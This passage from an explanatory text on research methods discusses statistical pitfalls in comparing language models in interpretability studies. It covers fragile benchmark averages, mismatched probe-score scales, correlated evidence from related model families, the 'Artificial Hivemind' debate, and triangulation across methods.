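Here u is the difficulty of a sentence. Both models are tested on the same sentences, so the analysis pairs their results automatically. The last term, v, is the random variation from one training run. With a single run of each model, b and v change together, so no software can separate them. She could still fit the statistical model without v, but b would then describe only these two trained networks.

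Pairs of models raise a similar problem because different pairs can share a model. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) reports results for many pairs of a source model and a target model. With ten models there are 90 such pairs, and one unusual model affects 18 of them. The paper gives two 95% intervals for each result, one from resampling models and one from resampling pairs as if they had no models in common. Claims about other models need the interval from resampling models.

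### An average that one dataset decides

A researcher may also compare two models on several datasets and report the average. Oh (2026), in *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, argues that a better average supports much less than the phrase "state of the art" implies. He analysed ten public leaderboards, mostly taking the top 20 models on each and comparing every pair. He called a comparison fragile if the model with the better average met any of these conditions:

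- It won on 60% of the datasets or fewer.
- Its average lead was at most a fifth of the standard deviation of its lead across datasets.
- Removing 20% of the datasets or fewer could reverse the ranking.

The share of fragile comparisons ranged from 39% on a general-knowledge benchmark for language models to 75% on a forecasting benchmark. It was higher among the top ten language models, whose scores were closest, than among the top 60. A significance test would not have caught all the fragile comparisons. On the forecasting benchmark, 65% of pairs differed significantly, so at least 39% of pairs were both significant and fragile.

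Suppose the researcher repeats her comparison on five kinds of text, and model B's lead over model A is 0.16 on film reviews, −0.01 on two other kinds and −0.02 on the remaining two. These numbers are invented too. The average lead is 0.02, as before, but model B leads only on film reviews, and without them it would trail by an average of 0.015. Reporting only the overall average would hide this more specific and interesting finding.

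Oh's thresholds are conventions, and he does not propose that papers must pass them. He accepts that an average can be a sensible way to choose a model, but asks authors to match their wording to the evidence, for example by writing "ranks first on this benchmark". This needs no new experiments. A probing paper could similarly report the number of datasets on which each model leads beside the average.

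### Scores on different scales

All of this assumes that a probe score of 0.87 means the same thing in every model. But a probe can score differently on two models that represent the same information, because the models differ in other ways.

**Depth.** *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) covers 11 models with 12 to 48 layers, so layer 10 is near the end of one network and in the first quarter of another. Dividing each layer's number by the last layer's number puts the curves on one axis, but one layer is then 8% of the depth of a 12-layer model and 2% of a 48-layer one. A peak at 50% in the first and 54% in the second is no evidence of a difference, because the gap is smaller than one layer of the 12-layer model. The percentage also depends on how the layers are numbered. The sixth of 12 layers is at 50% if the count starts at one, and at 5/11 = 45% if it starts at zero.

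Comparing models by relative depth also assumes that a deeper model spreads the same stages over more layers. Trott lists absolute and relative position as separate ways two models might correspond. If some early step always takes about three layers, dividing by total depth would create a difference between models that behave identically. A researcher can plot the curves both ways and see which brings them closer together, though with a handful of models the answer may be unclear.

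A linear probe learns one weight for each number in the activation, so it has more weights in a wider model. With 800 training sentences and 4,096 numbers, it can usually fit its training labels perfectly, whatever they are, and its test accuracy then depends strongly on how the researcher regularizes the weights. A fair comparison requires tuning the regularization separately for each model. Researchers can also reduce all activations to the same number of dimensions, but this may discard more of what matters in one model than in the other.

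Tokenisation, the splitting of text into fragments called tokens, differs between language models. If one model reads "unhappiness" as one token and another reads it as three, a score averaged over tokens is an average over different units in each model. Scoring whole words solves part of the problem, but the researcher must still decide whether to use a word's last token or an average of all its tokens. Song and colleagues found that tokenisation critically affected their results, and they list it among their limitations.

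Probe accuracies can differ between models because their chance levels differ. Some probes predict a property of the model itself, such as whether its answer is correct. If model A answers 60% of questions correctly and model B 90%, a probe that always predicts "correct" has an accuracy of 0.60 on A and 0.90 on B. *The Confidence Manifold* measures its probes with AUC, which avoids this problem because a useless probe gets 0.5 regardless of the balance of labels.

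Other rescalings have side effects. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) rescales accuracy on grammar tests so that differences near the 50% chance level shrink and differences above it stand out. Across three training seeds, the median disagreement on this scale was 0.020, and a tenth of the conditions were above 0.160. The rescaling makes disagreement small wherever all three models are near chance, so the low median may partly reflect conditions in which the models had learned little.

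### Adjusting for a baseline

The most common way to account for differences in width and architecture is to compare each model with its own null model. The random copies of model A had a mean accuracy of 0.71 at layer 6. Suppose that random copies of model B, which has wider activations, average 0.75.

| Score at layer 6 (invented) | Model A | Model B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw accuracy | 0.85 | 0.87 | B |
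| Accuracy minus the random copies' average | 0.14 | 0.12 | A |
| Share of the random copies' errors that the trained model removes | 48% | 48% | Neither |

The last row divides each model's gain by its room for improvement, giving 0.14/0.29 for model A and 0.12/0.25 for model B. All three scores are defensible. Subtraction treats a gain from 0.71 to 0.73 as equal to one from 0.95 to 0.97, although the first removes only 7% of the remaining errors and the second removes 40%. The share of errors removed becomes unstable when the random copies score close to 1. Both adjusted scores also include noise from the baseline, which is small with 20 random copies but can be as large as the gap with three.

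In the PolyPythias study, the choice of score changed a conclusion about real models. Raw probe scores rose with model size for both grammatical properties and properties of meaning. The researchers also calculated a codelength ratio, which compares how compactly a probe can describe the labels using the trained model's activations and using the untrained model's. A lower ratio is better. For properties of meaning, models with more than 100 million parameters had ratios 5 to 10 points lower than smaller models. For grammatical properties such as part of speech, the final ratios were similar at all sizes, so the larger models' advantage in raw scores had largely disappeared.

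## How much weight agreement between trends carries

Suppose the invented study now covers eight language models, and in all eight the probes are more accurate at mid-depth than at the last layer. The paper's main evidence is this agreement, on the reasoning that a false result would be unlikely to appear in all eight models. How unlikely depends on how many separate chances the result had to fail, and that number is often much smaller than the number of curves.

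### Independent lines of evidence

The philosopher William Wimsatt set out the general argument in a 1981 essay, which Soler, Trizio and colleagues (2012) reprinted in *Characterizing the Robustness of Science*. Wimsatt calls a result robust if several methods that are at least partly independent all lead to it. People trust that a table is there because they can both see and touch it, and few illusions would fool both senses in the same way.

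A conclusion supported by several independent lines of evidence is safer than one supported by only the strongest of them. If each of three lines has a 10% chance of being wrong, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1³ = 0.001. If instead half of each line's risk comes from a flaw that all three share, that flaw occurs with probability 0.05 and makes all three wrong at once. The chance that all three are wrong is then slightly above 0.05, about 50 times as high. Adding ten more lines with the same flaw would not bring it below 0.05.

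Wimsatt's example of failed independence comes from biology. Michael Wade surveyed twelve mathematical models of group selection, the idea that natural selection can favour some groups of organisms over others. Nearly all of them predicted that group selection would rarely matter. But when Wade bred flour beetles in the laboratory, group selection overwhelmed individual selection in the opposite direction. He then found five simplifying assumptions that many of the models shared. Every model included at least three of them, and five models included all five. Each assumption was unrealistic and weakened group selection.

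Some of the modellers were sympathetic to group selection, so a shared wish for the result does not explain the agreement. Wimsatt attributes it to simplifying habits the modellers shared without noticing. Interpretability researchers also share habits, such as using linear probes and averaging activations over a sentence. When they analyse eight models the same way, any errors those habits cause affect all eight results.

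### Eight models or three families

If the eight models were independent, a one-sided sign test would give their agreement a p-value of (1/2)⁸ = 0.004. But suppose four of the models are versions of one base model, three are versions of another, and the last is unrelated. If models from the same family always agree, there are only three independent results, and the p-value is (1/2)³ = 0.125. Three families can't reach 0.05 on this test, but five that all agree would give 0.031.

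Models from one family don't always agree, so the truth usually lies between these two figures. The effective number of indicators is a way to describe the middle ground. As with overlapping data splits, the average of k equally precise indicators whose errors have a correlation of r is only as precise as the average of n independent ones, where

n = k/(1 + (k − 1)r)

With eight indicators and r = 0.5, n is 8/4.5, or about 1.8. Adding more indicators helps little, because n cannot exceed 1/r, which is 2 here.

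The last column below gives the chance that all eight models favour mid-depth by luck. It uses the beta-binomial distribution, a standard model for yes-or-no results that tend to agree. Here r is now the correlation between those results.

| Correlation r | Effective number of indicators, out of eight | Chance that all eight favour mid-depth by luck |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 2% |
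| 0.25 | 2.9 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 44% |

Researchers rarely know r, which describes how often the indicators are wrong together. They cannot infer it from the similarity of the curves, which may be alike because they all track something real. In his study of attention heads that look back at the previous word fragment, Trott correlated the curves that show how this attention grows during training. The average correlation was 0.99 between runs of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. All of these curves start low and then rise, so they would correlate strongly even if the models differed somewhat in timing. Estimating r requires repeated training runs or repeated samples of text, and most studies have neither.

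### Where dependence comes from

Model ancestry is the easiest source of dependence to check. Developers often build a new model from an existing one, and Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, found a way to reconstruct these family trees from the models' outputs alone. They gave each model the opening of a text, sampled its continuation many times, and counted how often each continuation appeared. For two models with continuation frequencies P₁ and P₂, the similarity is

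S = Σ P₁P₂ / √(Σ P₁² × Σ P₂²)

and the distance between them is −log S. The sums run over all the texts and all the continuations. If one model continues a text with "a" 80% of the time and "b" 20% of the time, and another uses each half the time, S for that text is 0.5/√(0.68 × 0.5) = 0.86. Yax and colleagues found that 128 texts with 32 samples each were a good compromise between cost and precision. Their trees for 111 open and 45 closed models largely matched the known families.

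They also used the distances to predict benchmark scores. Because scores can be highly correlated within a family, they trained the predictor on all families but one and tested it on the one left out. A researcher with eight layer-wise curves could similarly remove one family at a time and check whether the common shape remains. Two unrelated models may also end up close together on such a tree because they learned from similar text. That would be a problem for someone tracing the history of models, but it is useful for someone counting independent evidence.

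Shared training data can produce agreement without shared ancestry. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained 18 small models, six each of three designs: a transformer, a recurrent network (RWKV) and a state-space model (Mamba). They compared the probabilities that the models gave to tens of thousands of words in new sentences. From training step 80 of 4,000 onward, the correlation between models was at least 0.93, across designs as well as random seeds. The models also went through the same phases, with predictions that first resembled the overall frequencies of words, then those of word pairs, and then those of longer sequences.

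Models of all three architectures were trained on the same text, in the same order and with the same tokenization. This setup is good for testing whether architecture matters, and it matters little for these phases. But as evidence about language models in general, 18 runs on one corpus are closer to one case than to 18. Michaelov and colleagues partly filled this gap by testing existing transformers, including some trained on another corpus, and found the same phases. All the test sentences were English.

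Three simple properties explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' predictions: how common a word is, how often it follows the preceding words, and how close its meaning is to theirs. Much of the agreement could therefore come from the statistics of the text, which any successful predictor has to learn. The finding is still interesting, but each model is not independent evidence of a deeper similarity in how the models work.

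More families would help, but Trott points out that the models available for study are not a representative sample of possible models, because developers release what suits their research or commercial aims. He also distinguishes five ways mechanisms in two models can correspond. They can do the same job, appear at the same stage of training, sit at the same depth, connect to other parts in the same way, or have a similar geometry in the weights. A paper that reports converging trends should therefore state what converges, since eight curves can all rise and fall but peak at quite different depths.

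Metrics depend on each other when a researcher computes them from the same activations. Accuracy, AUC and selectivity at layer 6 all use the same sentences and often the same fitted probe, so an odd batch of sentences affects all three. Results from different layers of one network also depend on each other. In the dead-salmon study, sentiment probes beat guessing at every layer of BERT but did not beat probes on random networks, so training may not have caused the effect even though it appeared at every layer.

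Showing only some results can make trends appear to agree when they don't. Suppose a researcher draws 16 curves that have no real trend, each equally likely to rise or fall. There is a 60% chance that at least eight will rise. If she shows eight rising curves in the main figure and leaves out the others, a reader who applies the sign test will calculate p = 0.004. She may not intend to mislead anyone and may sincerely think the omitted metrics are less suitable. Choosing among analyses can have the same effect. Mahale's analyses of one model on one task were split almost evenly between early and late layers, so a figure could have shown dozens of agreeing analyses for either claim.

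### The Artificial Hivemind

A recent dispute about language models' writing involves most of these problems. Jiang and colleagues argued in 2025 that different models answer open-ended requests so similarly that they amount to an "Artificial Hivemind". In their main example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors involving time, and the answers seemed to form two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined the claim in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, using 15 newer models and 12 topics that they chose before collecting data.

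They present five lines of evidence against the two clusters and acknowledge that three of these rely on the same embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model assigns to each text. These three are a two-dimensional plot, an analysis of how the variance spreads over dimensions, and the results of three clustering algorithms. All three lines count against two tight clusters, and the algorithms found anywhere from 4 to 52 clusters per topic.

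For the fourth line of evidence, Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model read each answer and name what it compared time to, without using embeddings. The river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, and in 85.1% of those that offered a single metaphor. Of 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues had collected, 90.2% used the river and 3.3% used weaving. Like the other lines of evidence, these results show that there are not two main clusters. But a reader who saw only the embedding results might have concluded that the answers were varied, when most used the same metaphor.

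Time was the least varied of the 12 topics within models, and the third least varied when the researchers pooled all the models. A figure that shows only time therefore makes models look more alike than a figure on a typical topic would.

The shared prompt also accounts for some of the similarity. Jiang and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, whose median similarity is about 0.11 on a scale where identical texts score 1. Schaeffer and colleagues instead looked at pairs of answers that responded to the same prompt with different ideas. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8, Jiang and colleagues' threshold for convergence. In the original study, 61% of same-prompt pairs exceeded that threshold, so the shared prompt does not account for all of the similarity.

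Schaeffer and colleagues then tested whether rewording a prompt makes the answers more varied. One rewording asked the model to act as a poet who avoids clichés. They measured variety with three metrics at three levels (within each model, between models, and over all answers pooled) for each of 12 topics, which gives 108 comparisons per rewording. Even the least effective of the five rewordings produced more variety than the plain prompt in about 86 of the 108. A sign test that treated the comparisons as independent would give p ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

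The 108 comparisons reuse the same 12 topics, so the researchers ran a separate test over topics for each combination of rewording, metric and level. The smallest p-value such a test can give is (1/2)¹² = 0.00024, about a million times larger than the p-value from treating all 108 comparisons as independent. In 25 of the 30 tests within models and over pooled answers, the rewording won on all 12 topics and so reached this minimum. The effect was weaker between models, and on one metric the poet prompt won on only one topic. The main result holds under this stricter analysis, but a single p-value for all 108 comparisons would have hidden the exception.

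The three metrics also ranked the six prompts almost identically, both within models and in the pooled answers. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the result does not depend on the choice of metric. But the agreement also means that the metrics are nearly interchangeable, so the second and third add little to the first. When a language model labelled the ideas instead, the most common idea became less dominant under two of the rewordings, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not a significant increase. The labels support part of the embedding results, and the researchers limit their claim accordingly.

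### Judging a figure by eye

Most readers judge agreement between curves by eye. Statisticians can test such judgements with a line-up. The researcher hides the real plot among 19 plots of null data and asks someone who has not seen the data to pick the one that stands out. If the null hypothesis is true, the viewer will pick the real plot with probability 1/20, so a correct choice gives p = 0.05.

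In a 2013 experiment on simulated regression data, Majumder, Hofmann and Cook compared viewers' judgments of line-ups with conventional tests. The viewers did about as well as the conventional test, and better when the data violated the test's assumptions. This makes line-ups attractive for layer-wise figures, since no standard test exists for whether several curves share a shape.

In the invented study, each null plot would show eight curves from random-weight copies of the eight models, with the same sentences and axes. The researcher should first rescale every curve to run from 0 to 1. Otherwise viewers could pick out the real plot because trained models score higher, which is not the claim being tested. If viewers cannot pick it out after rescaling, the plots give no visible sign that the common peak came from training. Other claims would need different null plots. A correct choice would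 not show that the eight trained models are independent evidence, because random copies do not reproduce the dependence that comes from shared training data.

Extra viewers add less evidence than one might expect, because people tend to notice the same oddities. If three of five people pick the real plot from the same line-up, a binomial calculation gives p ≈ 0.001, but a real plot that happens by luck to be the most striking of the 20 could attract all five. Showing each viewer a different set of null plots reduces this problem. If all five still choose the real plot, it has stood out against 95 null plots, which gives p = 1/96, or about 0.01, even if the viewers have identical taste. A reader of a published figure has no null plots for comparison, and usually reads a caption describing the trend before looking for it.

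### Agreement planned in advance

Epidemiologists face a similar problem because they often cannot run the experiment that would settle a question. They call combining different kinds of evidence triangulation. *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017) defines it as integrating results from several approaches whose main sources of bias differ and are largely unrelated. The approaches must address the same question, and researchers should state the main biases of each and, where they can, the direction of each bias. Ideally some of the biases run in opposite directions, because then no single bias could explain why the results agree.

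Lawlor and colleagues do not count several statistical methods on one dataset as triangulation, since an unmeasured difference between the groups would bias them all. In *Causal inference with observational data*, Hammerton and Munafò (2021) allow triangulation within one broad type of method, but consider it most powerful when the methods are fundamentally different. By either standard, agreement among three scores from one set of probes adds little evidence. Even different methods can be biased by the same fault in the data. The commentary *Triangulation in biomedical research* gives the example of a data source that records the outcome wrongly and so biases several methods in the same direction.

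A probe and an intervention would make a better pair. A probe may place a mechanism too early, because it can detect a property before the model uses it. An intervention may place it too late, because shifting activations in a late layer can write the answer almost directly into the output, as Rana conceded in *The Shape of Wisdom*. If both methods indicate the same layer, neither bias easily explains the agreement. Rana's own checks come close to this design, but they used centroids from the same training questions, so a fault in those questions would affect both.

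Researchers can also vary the data so that a suspected shortcut would give the wrong answer. Gutierrez, Glymour and Davey Smith (2025), in *Evidence triangulation in health research*, describe this as a cross-context comparison, in which a bias that matters in one population is absent or reversed in another. In the invented study, the probe may only be detecting words such as "awful". The researcher could add sentences such as "not awful at all", where the word suggests the wrong label. A mid-depth peak on both kinds of sentence would be better evidence than the same peak on a second collection of ordinary reviews.

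Hammerton and Munafò stress that researchers should choose their approaches beforehand, and could register the plan, instead of collecting agreeing results afterwards. Agreement is also less likely to occur by luck when the researcher has predicted the result. Suppose she predicts that three methods will each find a peak within one layer of layer 6 in a 12-layer model. If the methods were independent and every layer were equally likely to be the peak, all three would succeed with probability (3/12)³ = 0.016. If she had only noticed afterwards that the second and third methods peaked within one layer of the first, the probability would be about 0.06.

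A good plan also includes a case where the trend should disappear, which epidemiologists call a negative control. Hammerton and Munafò point out that smoking is as strongly associated with homicide as with suicide. Because smoking is implausible as a cause of homicide, its association with suicide may not be causal either. A larger study would give a smaller p-value for the association with suicide without removing this doubt. For the eight layer-wise curves, random-weight copies of the models can serve as the negative control. If the mid-depth peak remains in them, the sign test's p = 0.004 is no evidence that the peak came from training.

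Agreement between a probe and an intervention can be stronger evidence than a single small p-value if it was predicted beforehand and is absent in the random copies. However, Hammerton and Munafò describe triangulation as still largely qualitative, so there is no agreed way to calculate how much the second approach adds. They also note that a suitable negative control can be hard to find. A probe and an intervention may disagree simply because they measure different things. Lawlor and colleagues treat such disagreement as a guide to the next study, because knowing how each approach is likely to be biased helps researchers decide what to test.
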